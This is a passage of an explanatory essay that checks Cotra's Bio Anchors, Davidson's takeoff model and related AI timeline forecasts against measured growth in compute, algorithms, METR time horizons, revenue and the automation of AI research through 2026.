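| Yearly growth in physical computation | Yearly gain in algorithms | Year the largest run reaches 10³⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.87 times (Cotra) | 1.32 times (Cotra) | 2047 |
| 3.6 times | 1.32 times | 2038 |
| 1.87 times | 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2038 |
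| 1.87 times | 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2034 |
| 3.6 times | 3 times | 2032 |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, Alexander is right that the rate of algorithmic progress matters most. Correcting that rate removes 13 of the 15 years between the first row and the last. Faster progress both puts today's models closer to the requirement and shortens the time needed to close the remaining gap. At Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate, the correction removes nine years, no more than the correction to physical computation does.

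However, Cotra also capped algorithmic progress. From the level of 2020, she allowed two orders of magnitude (OOMs) of improvement for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the medium-horizon and genome anchors, four for long horizons and five for evolution. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would reach the two-OOM cap by 2024 and the three-OOM cap by the end of 2026. The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. With a hard cap of three OOMs and physical computation growing at Cotra's rate, the largest run reaches that anchor's median in about 2043. Faster algorithmic progress would bring that date forward only if the cap were also raised, because even at Cotra's rate algorithms reach the cap by about 2040.

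Davidson's model is less sensitive to this input. He thought a faster rate would save two to five years, which isn't enough to explain the gap between 2043 and 2030.

*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, shows that other changes can have a similar effect. Hobbhahn assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which is still much slower than threefold a year. He also thought a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computation per second, where Cotra had allowed ten times the brain's, and he gave the evolution and genome anchors much less weight. His best guess for the median was 2036, against Cotra's 2052. In Cotra's formula, a smaller model also needs less training data, so his change to the model's size lowers the training requirement by about 2.7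 OOMs, equivalent to nearly six years of progress at his growth rates.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a forum reply to the retrospective, argues that the requirement was always the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it badly wrong. A lower requirement would have made the forecast date earlier, as Davidson's rerun with a smaller median showed. But nobody will know whether Cotra's requirement was wrong until somebody trains TAI. Anyone who says now that one input made the date late is assuming that the requirement was about right and that TAI will arrive around 2030. Algorithmic progress is the clearest error so far partly because researchers have been able to check it.

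### A model that hinges on a few inputs

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a related criticism before most of these measurements existed. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of it, Bio Anchors was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. With enough cheap computation, even repeating evolution becomes affordable. In nostalgebraist's figures, about three more OOMs of computation raised the probability of TAI from 34% to 52%, and about four more raised it to 78%. That is roughly six percentage points per OOM, as expected from a forecast that spreads its probability over some 20 OOMs.

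Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. But he agreed with nostalgebraist that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had mentioned Cotra's algorithmic forecast almost in passing, as another reason for doubt.

An estimate with many inputs can still be good. The forum reply gives the example of multiplying five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, so the typical total error is √5 × 0.3 = 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of between four and five. This reasoning fails when one guess is much worse than the others. It also works poorly for growth rates, because their errors compound. Using an annual growth factor of 1.32 instead of 3 understates progress by a factor of more than 3,000 after ten years.

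Hobbhahn thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the growth rates and put a probability distribution only on the requirement. In the table above, someone who considered yearly gains of 1.32, 2.1 and 3 equally likely would get 2047, 2038 or 2034 for a single requirement, instead of the one year that a fixed rate gives. Allowing for this uncertainty would have given more weight to early dates. Alexander points out that Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance of TAI arriving as early as the current median expectation. He thinks a formal sensitivity analysis, which tests how much each input changes the result, might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial.

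Varying the inputs might not have been enough. Davidson did so and still got a median of 2043. He also ranked the inputs by how much they affected takeoff speed, with the training requirement first and the effective FLOP gap second. Such a test covers only the range the forecaster considers plausible, so an important input can look minor if its true value lies near the edge of that range or beyond it.

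### Whether the inputs followed the date

A less charitable explanation for the late date is that Cotra chose her inputs partly by whether the result looked reasonable. If she had started with a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted another input until it did. A comment under *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that any bureaucracy can commission a long report with equations and find somebody who will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it. On this view, correcting one input afterwards proves little.

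Cotra's 2022 update gives the suspicion some support. She moved her median date ten years earlier and wrote that most of the changes came from further thought and conversation rather than from events. Opinion around her was also moving toward earlier dates. With so many adjustable inputs, she could also have defended an earlier date in 2020.

Alexander considered this explanation but came to doubt it. Cotra had little evidence on algorithmic progress to choose from, and even the unadjusted rate would have given a date that now looks late. Her other choices don't all point towards a late date. Her billion-dollar figure for a training run, for example, was far above what superforecasters expected, and someone who wanted a comfortable answer could easily have picked a smaller number.

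None of this rules out an unconscious pull towards respectable dates. The same pull could affect today's forecasters, for whom 2030 has become a respectable date, so agreement with them is weak evidence that Crox's version of the model is right.

### How long the measured rates can last

If the largest training run kept growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, it would reach the median of the evolution anchor, 10⁴¹ FLOP, in 2037. The physical computation for that run would cost around $14 trillion, even if FLOP per dollar kept improving by 49% a year. So the measured rates can't continue all the way up Cotra's scale.

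The measured rates could last a few more years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, and the paper follows this trend through 2028. But customer demand is growing faster than the supply of computation, so developers face a harder choice between training models and running them.

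Crox expected energy supply to become a serious obstacle at about 10²⁹ physical FLOP, chip production and training data at about 10³⁰, and communication delays inside data centres at about 10³¹. If the largest training run grows 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4, it will pass 10²⁹ FLOP in 2029 and 10³⁰ in 2031. Reaching Davidson's 10³⁶ effective FLOP by 2032 would take about 3 × 10³⁰ physical FLOP, which is above both levels.

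Earlier reports of a slowdown were premature. According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch's own 2022 study found slower growth among large models after 2016, and another researcher reported in 2023 that growth had slowed since about 2017. After those reports, training computation kept growing about fivefold a year.

When growth in computation slows, algorithmic progress may slow too, because many of its gains depend on scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, attributes less than 10% of the efficiency gains up to 2025 to innovations that help equally at every scale.

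To see how much a slowdown matters, suppose that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until the end of 2029 and 2.5-fold a year after that:

| Requirement, in 2020 FLOP | Year reached without a slowdown | Year reached with a slowdown after 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10³³ | 2029 | 2029 |
| 10³⁶ | 2032 | 2035 |
| 10³⁸ (long horizon) | 2034 | 2040 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2037 | 2048 |

A slowdown makes no difference if the requirement is low enough for developers to meet before the slowdown starts, but it causes a delay of more than a decade if the requirement is as high as the evolution anchor. The measured rates therefore move some parts of Cotra's forecast forward more than others. They concentrate much of the probability in the years before about 2030 and leave a long tail after that.

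## When capabilities were expected and what has arrived

Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all put dates on very capable AI, but they had different events in mind:

| Forecast | Event | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster | 15% by 2036, 50% by 2050 |
| Davidson, 2021 | AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036 |
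| Carlsmith, 2021 | It becomes feasible to build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power | 65% by 2070 |
| Cotra, 2022 | The same as in 2020, but reached with less capable AI | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can readily do about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a professional | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2043 |

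Cotra told Filan that the world economy doubles about every 25 years, and that with transformative AI it would double every two and a half. Annual growth would rise from 2.8% to about 32%. She gave a figure for 2036 to check Karnofsky's 2016 estimate for that year. Her forecast assumes that no outside event, such as a government ban, halts AI research.

Davidson's 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%, comes from his 2021 report on semi-informative priors, where he deliberately ignored most of the evidence about how AI was progressing. Carlsmith's event is easier to satisfy than the others because the AI has to beat the best humans only at some set of tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion, and because nobody has to build it, as long as somebody could afford to.

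### Cotra's 2022 update

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the level of capability she thought was needed. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because it would speed up AI progress many times over. For example, if the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made progress ten times faster would shorten that to one year.

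This also made short training horizons more plausible. She had argued for long horizons mainly because she thought TAI would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence that developers could train this ability cheaply, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. A coding model could learn from public code, companies' private code and recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Code also shows most of the reasoning behind it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind the experiment.

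Her original short-horizon anchor had an average horizon of about 32 subjective seconds. She later gave significant weight to a horizon of about one second, as for a language model predicting text. That lowers the training requirement by another 1.5 orders of magnitude.

She gave the remaining reasons less weight. She expected companies to invest more in research as AI became profitable, and early AI systems to do some of that research. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. She also corrected the price of computation.

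One consideration favored a later forecast. In 2020, Cotra had assumed that the data a model needs grows more slowly than its size. Under the Chinchilla rule, a brain-sized model would need more data than she had thought. One reader objected that discovering a better way to train can't increase the compute needed to reach TAI. That is true if a forecaster fixes a level of performance and estimates the compute needed to reach it. But Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so the new rule raised her estimate of the compute needed to train it.

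Other readers questioned the shape of Cotra's new forecast. She gave about 10% by 2026, then added only 5 percentage points over the four years to 2030 and 20 over the next six. Her probabilities then rose by nearly four points a year from 2036 to 2040 and by only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra defended a late slowdown by arguing that spending couldn't keep growing so fast, but she agreed that 10% by 2026 seemed a bit high and was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028.

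She also acknowledged the social pressures on her. A large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to change her forecast slowly. But most of her friends expected TAI soon, and for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and rarely that they were too early.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how AI's abilities have grown since then. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

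chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

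METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about ten times a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) took up a sizable share of spending on computation.

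By then METR was running out of tasks that the latest models couldn't do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even the revised set had relatively few of them. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown that the forum post predicted had not yet appeared.

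Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links these results to training, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

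Even on software, the horizon overstates how much of a job AI can take over. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and people who know it would often finish sooner. Its original tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

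### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Davidson's more recent model, written with Houlden, is about how fast AI could improve itself after automating AI research. Cotra, now at METR, has kept making forecasts with dates close enough to check.

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest measured time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The record then was about five hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave less weight to this estimate than to the fact that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. By March she expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

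Assuming a 40-hour work week, the November result is well above her January median but well below her March guess. The comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks since January and GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

Cotra also pointed to software projects far longer than any task in METR's set. Given very precise instructions, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run) and had converted a large game to run on a different system. Each would have taken a person weeks or months. The agents' work had flaws, but it was better than most people expected.

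Cotra doubts that a time horizon this long means much. Debugging one fault may be a true one-hour task, since several people can't usefully divide it, but a year-long project is usually a collection of much shorter tasks. If it were only that, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work could take on projects of any size, with some managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from an understanding of the whole that their written plans don't capture.

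AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but none solved its hardest problem. Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad.

In January she also gave a 10% chance to a more extreme event, that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She meant that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave 5% to AI that outdoes the world's leading expert in every field, and 2.5% to AI that could maintain itself and grow without any humans. Asterisk magazine's introduction to her debate with a journalist (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*) describes her as thinking that such self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, but her 2.5% forecast shows that she did not expect it within the year.

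She has said less about the decades that Bio Anchors covered. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, she said there was a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. That would be a larger change than the one she forecast in 2020, when she gave even odds of TAI by 2050.

### Whether TAI or AGI has arrived

The world economy is not growing by anything like 32% a year, so TAI has not arrived by the economic part of Cotra's definition. This isn't quite conclusive, because a model that companies have already trained might still transform the economy later.

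Tests of the models' abilities make this unlikely, at least when judged against Cotra's 2020 picture of a model that can replace almost any remote worker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

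Her lower bar of 2022 is closer to being met. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. That is a large effect, but well short of the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's illustration.

Davidson's standard for AGI is stricter than either of Cotra's. His takeoff report for Open Philanthropy defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, including how a plumber makes sense of what he sees. AGI must be able to do about 100% of these tasks, so an AI that does even one large category of work badly doesn't qualify. Judgement-heavy research is one such category, according to METR's evidence.

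Because "readily" allows organisations a year to adapt their work to AI, a model that fails a test today might pass after a year of adjustments. But the adjustments would have to improve results greatly for models that produced no useful evaluation at all.

The event Carlsmith forecast is the hardest to judge. Today's agents make and carry out plans, and complete software projects that would take a skilled person months. Whether they beat the *best* humans at enough important tasks is already debatable, 44 years before his deadline, and depends on which tasks count.

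None of the main forecasts has therefore come true or reached its deadline. The first deadline to pass will be 2026, but Cotra's 2022 forecast gave only about a 10% chance by then, so she expected it to pass without the event happening. The next are Davidson's 10% by 2029 and Cotra's 15% by 2030.

### What the reports expected along the way

Cotra's method gave almost no predictions about what AI would be able to do before it became transformative. She based it on the brain's computation rather than on the abilities of existing models, and in her 2022 update she admitted that this left her unsure what to expect in the near term. To illustrate the difficulty, she asked how good a mouse would be at coding if people had spent thousands of years breeding mice for it.

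The one exception she identified was her prediction that developers would not find a cheap way to train models to learn new skills efficiently. She said she would be proved wrong if a model trained on many video games could then learn to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours, or if a model became good at language after reading only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

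This prediction seems to have held up so far. In the forecasting report *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo named difficulty learning continuously after training and difficulty learning from little data as two especially plausible limitations of current AI. He thought AI had improved somewhat at both but couldn't tell by how much.

But AI later completed week-long tasks without any clear breakthrough of this kind. Cotra was probably right that efficient learning is hard to train but underestimated in 2020 how much AI could do without it. That supports her later decision to put more weight on short horizons.

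In the 2022 update, Cotra also expected coding models to speed up AI research before AI could learn unfamiliar skills as people do. These coding models would learn inefficiently and stay close to their training data. Coding has since become one of AI's strongest areas. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early 2026.

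Her view of the market was less accurate. In August 2022 she was surprised that companies had not turned language models into more products, such as personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, or coding assistants that people were more excited about. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. In December 2024 she underestimated revenue again, predicting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annual rate of $17 billion a year later. The actual rate was about $30.5 billion.

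Davidson's model offers more to check. Open Philanthropy lists several events that the model can date, including AI that could readily add $10 trillion a year to the world economy and AI whose cognitive output exceeds that of 10 billion people. The model can't date others that matter for safety, such as AI becoming better than people at persuasion or deception. Most of the listed events are still hard to observe because they concern what AI *could* do if organisations adopted it wherever it was profitable.

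Revenue gives a rough check on the early part of Davidson's forecast. In 2023 he took estimates of a $10 billion to $100 billion AI market as a sign that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. At 1%, AI would add about $500 billion a year to the economy.

The AI Futures group put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold annually. That growth would bring it to about $80 billion by the end of 2026, and Cotra's median forecast for the three companies she tracks was $110 billion. Both are far below $500 billion, although customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it. If revenue kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would pass $500 billion around the start of 2028 and $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy in 2023, at the end of 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives this extrapolation only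 limited weight, because growth in every earlier technology boom eventually levelled off.

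## The speed of takeoff and the automation of AI research

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model mainly to estimate takeoff speed, which he defined as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Workers earn roughly half of the world's $100 trillion output, so AI at the 20% threshold could add about $10 trillion a year. He admitted that this threshold was fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

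This measures how quickly AI's capabilities improve. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson treats the effect on the economy separately, because regulation or a shortage of equipment could delay it. For the economy, he uses a test from Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so nobody can apply the test yet.

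### The loop

In each step of the model, the effective compute of the largest training run determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Automation raises research output and GDP, which raise effective compute in the next step. The model counts a task as automated only if there are also enough chips to run AI in place of everyone doing that task.

Suppose AI automates a share x of all tasks. People move to the tasks that remain, so if AI merely matches their old output on the rest, output on every task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). AI can go on to produce far more than people did, but the tasks it can't do limit how much this helps. Davidson's best guess for that limit is the cube of the first factor:

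1/(1 − x) ≤ gain in output ≤ 1/(1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half raises it by a factor of 2 to 8. The same formula applies to research. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, four times the return he found for software.

Tasks that need machines rather than thought set another limit. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is computing power for experiments.

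### The effective FLOP gap

The length of takeoff depends on how far AI has to go and how fast it gets there. Davidson called the distance the effective FLOP gap: how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of tasks. His best guess was 4 OOMs, and he considered anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He had four main kinds of evidence, apart from an upper limit set by how much computation AGI itself needs:

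- **Language models.** GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, and 300 × 300 is about 5 OOMs.
- **Brains.** People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher. Extrapolating "heroically", as he put it, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times more training computation, or 2 OOMs.
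- **Horizon length.** If training on ten-second problems is enough for 20% of tasks but the rest require month-long ones, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.
- **Workflows.** Firms often have to redesign a job before AI can do part of it. If that is hard, AI able to take over 20% of tasks may already be nearly good enough for the rest, which suggests a smaller gap.

The evidence from brains does not account for AI being much better at some tasks than others, which means even a limited system can automate a good deal. Progress since 2023 has been very uneven across tasks, so the lowest estimates now look less plausible.

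### From eight years to three

Davidson first calculated how long takeoff would last if AI gave no help. The growth rates in his simplified calculation average about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. Modelling investment in more detail, with additional bottlenecks, raised this to 12 years. Including AI's help cut it to five years.

A toy calculation of his explains the size of that cut. Let x be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose progress runs at a speed of 1 without AI's help and 1/x with it. Going from x = 0.8 to x = 0 takes 0.8 units of time without AI's help and 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units with it, so the help makes takeoff 2.5 times shorter.

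The median takeoff across the 10,000 simulations was shorter still, at about three years. Ruling out combinations of a wide gap and a low computing requirement for AGI, which are impossible, lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work removed another year.

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
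| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, AI research only | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own view, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

Davidson's own range is wider than the model's because the model leaves out both sudden breakthroughs and delays in putting AI to use. He gave about a 6% chance that AI would jump ahead by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress somewhere around the human level. Even without such a jump, takeoff could be quick. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that this makes "slow takeoff", the usual term for a gradual transition, misleading.

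Davidson expected it to take less than a year to get from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks. He reasoned that by the time developers could train AGI, they could run enough copies of it to multiply the labour in software research more than tenfold. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, so he thought the next doubling would take a month or less. He gave about a 65% chance that software would then improve faster and faster for a while, even without more chips. The need for large experiments and months-long training runs could prevent this.

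### Wake-up and the investment surge

The model doesn't explain why anyone invests. Davidson assumed that companies and governments would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, although a footnote to Open Philanthropy's summary gives 3%. Worldwide spending on AI chips would then double every three years. The share of those chips used for the largest run would grow about threefold a year until it reached a cap. (He also gives this as a growth rate of 72%, which with continuous compounding is closer to a doubling.)

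Spending rose much faster than that. In 2023 Davidson put investment in AI software and hardware at tens of billions of dollars a year, and by 2026 the industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion. The computing power of AI chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar is growing about 1.5-fold a year, so spending on chips is growing about 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 16 months.

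The surge also came before the event that Davidson expected to trigger it. On his scale, 6% of tasks is worth about $3 trillion a year. The leading AI companies will probably end 2026 with combined annual revenue of around $100 billion. Their customers may gain far more than they pay, but probably not 30 times more. Either investors acted on what they expected AI to do later, or most of what AI can already do is unused.

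Until 2025, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. If the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the share used in the largest run doubled annually, roughly as Davidson expected after wake-up. But no run larger than Grok 4's has become known since July 2025. If there hasn't been one, the share has fallen by more than two-thirds, because the supply of chips kept growing while developers used them to run experiments and serve customers.

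In Davidson's model, a short takeoff is more likely if the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when AI can do 20% of tasks, because a developer can then cross part of the gap to 100% within a year or two by using more chips. Most of his simulated takeoffs of less than a year had either a small gap and plenty of room to add chips, or AI that was already doing much of the research.

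### Today's models on Davidson's scale

Davidson guessed, almost certainly correctly, that AI trained with 10²⁷ effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest run at the time, would not be able to readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. All the estimates of algorithmic progress put Grok 4 past that level, at between 2 × 10²⁷ and 1.2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. The best models of late 2024 had probably passed it too. Firms have since had two years to build those models into their work, twice the one year that "readily" allows, and have automated nowhere near 20% of cognitive tasks. Few firms made this a priority, and many switched to newer models, but they would hardly have overlooked an opportunity worth $10 trillion a year.

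It was also a cautious guess, since he expected AI to reach 20% only at 10³². The lower thresholds are a harder test. In the model's code, with his best-guess settings, AI automates its first tasks at 10³⁰ effective FLOP, 5% of tasks at about 4 × 10³⁰ and 10% at about 1.4 × 10³¹. Repeating Grok 4's training run with the algorithms of December 2026 would amount to only about 6 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP, even if algorithms have improved threefold a year. In the model, AI of that size therefore automates nothing, but in reality AI agents write software that companies pay for.

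The thresholds for automating the first few percent of tasks look too high, unless someone has trained a much larger model without disclosing it. Crox's recalculation lowered the requirement for full automation by the same factor, but this doesn't follow, because the easy tasks may have been easier than Davidson thought without the hard ones being easier too.

Davidson also reported how fast things would be improving at various times before full automation. His median doubling times, in years, can be set beside current ones:

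| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | Recent measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 | about 25 |

Full automation is one to two years away judging by algorithms, two to five judging by chip prices, and more than ten judging by world output. The estimate from algorithms is misleadingly short because Davidson started from a rate of progress that was too slow. Researchers were probably already doubling efficiency about every eight months before AI gave them much help. The estimate from world output is misleadingly long because the model leaves out the time it takes to put AI to use.

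### AI in AI research

Automation matters most for takeoff in AI research, and OpenAI has published two sets of measurements from its own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

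Agents' success rates also generally rose between January and July. OpenAI had an AI system estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent had completed it, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. But agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers work that agents finished without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

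Besides carrying out assigned tasks, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call taste. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures group, reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this skill on tasks whose outcomes can be checked. The evaluation led Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, to raise his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves.

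Tasks of this kind leave out the choice of research problem because it is harder to score than the choice of a good experiment for a given problem. In TASTE, a different benchmark built by Anthropic, a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only about 77% of the time, which shows how hard it is to establish a right answer for this kind of judgement.

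Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers differ even more. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* collects several. METR's study of software developers found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this range is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the estimated speed-up for coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for all the labour in AI research.

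### Why these figures don't give the share of tasks automated

Davidson's model requires a figure for the share of tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. He acknowledged in the *Takeoff speeds report* that most such quantities are not straightforward to measure.

OpenAI's 46% success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers presumably hold back many tasks they expect agents to do badly, so the success rate on all tasks of that length would be lower. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. Agent working hours measure effort rather than results, and a researcher can run four agents on the same problem and discard three of the answers. However, current use may understate what agents could do if a laboratory spent a year reorganising its work around them.

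A speed-up can at least be converted into a share by running Davidson's formula backwards. If AI makes research labour s times as productive, the share automated lies between 1 − s^(−1/3) and 1 − 1/s:

| Estimate | Speed-up | Implied share of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, developers, low end | 1.04 times | 1% to 4% |
| METR, developers, high end | 1.2 times | 6% to 17% |
| Greenblatt, AI research labour | 1.7 times | 16% to 41% |
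| Anthropic staff survey, coding | 4 times | 37% to 75% |

The conversion is crude. Three of the four rows are about coding, which is only part of AI research. The formula also assumes that AI takes over whole tasks, but much of today's gain comes from people and agents working together on tasks.

Still, it allows a rough check on Crox, whose central scenario had AI able to automate about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and at least 20% by the end of 2026. By Davidson's formula, 20% corresponds to a speed-up of between 1.25 and 1.95 times. Greenblatt's estimate falls within that range, and METR's is just below it. OpenAI's success rate doubled between March and October, which suggests that AI has improved since those estimates. AI has probably reached or nearly reached the 20% mark, but the evidence doesn't rule out a share of only 10%.

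### The critics

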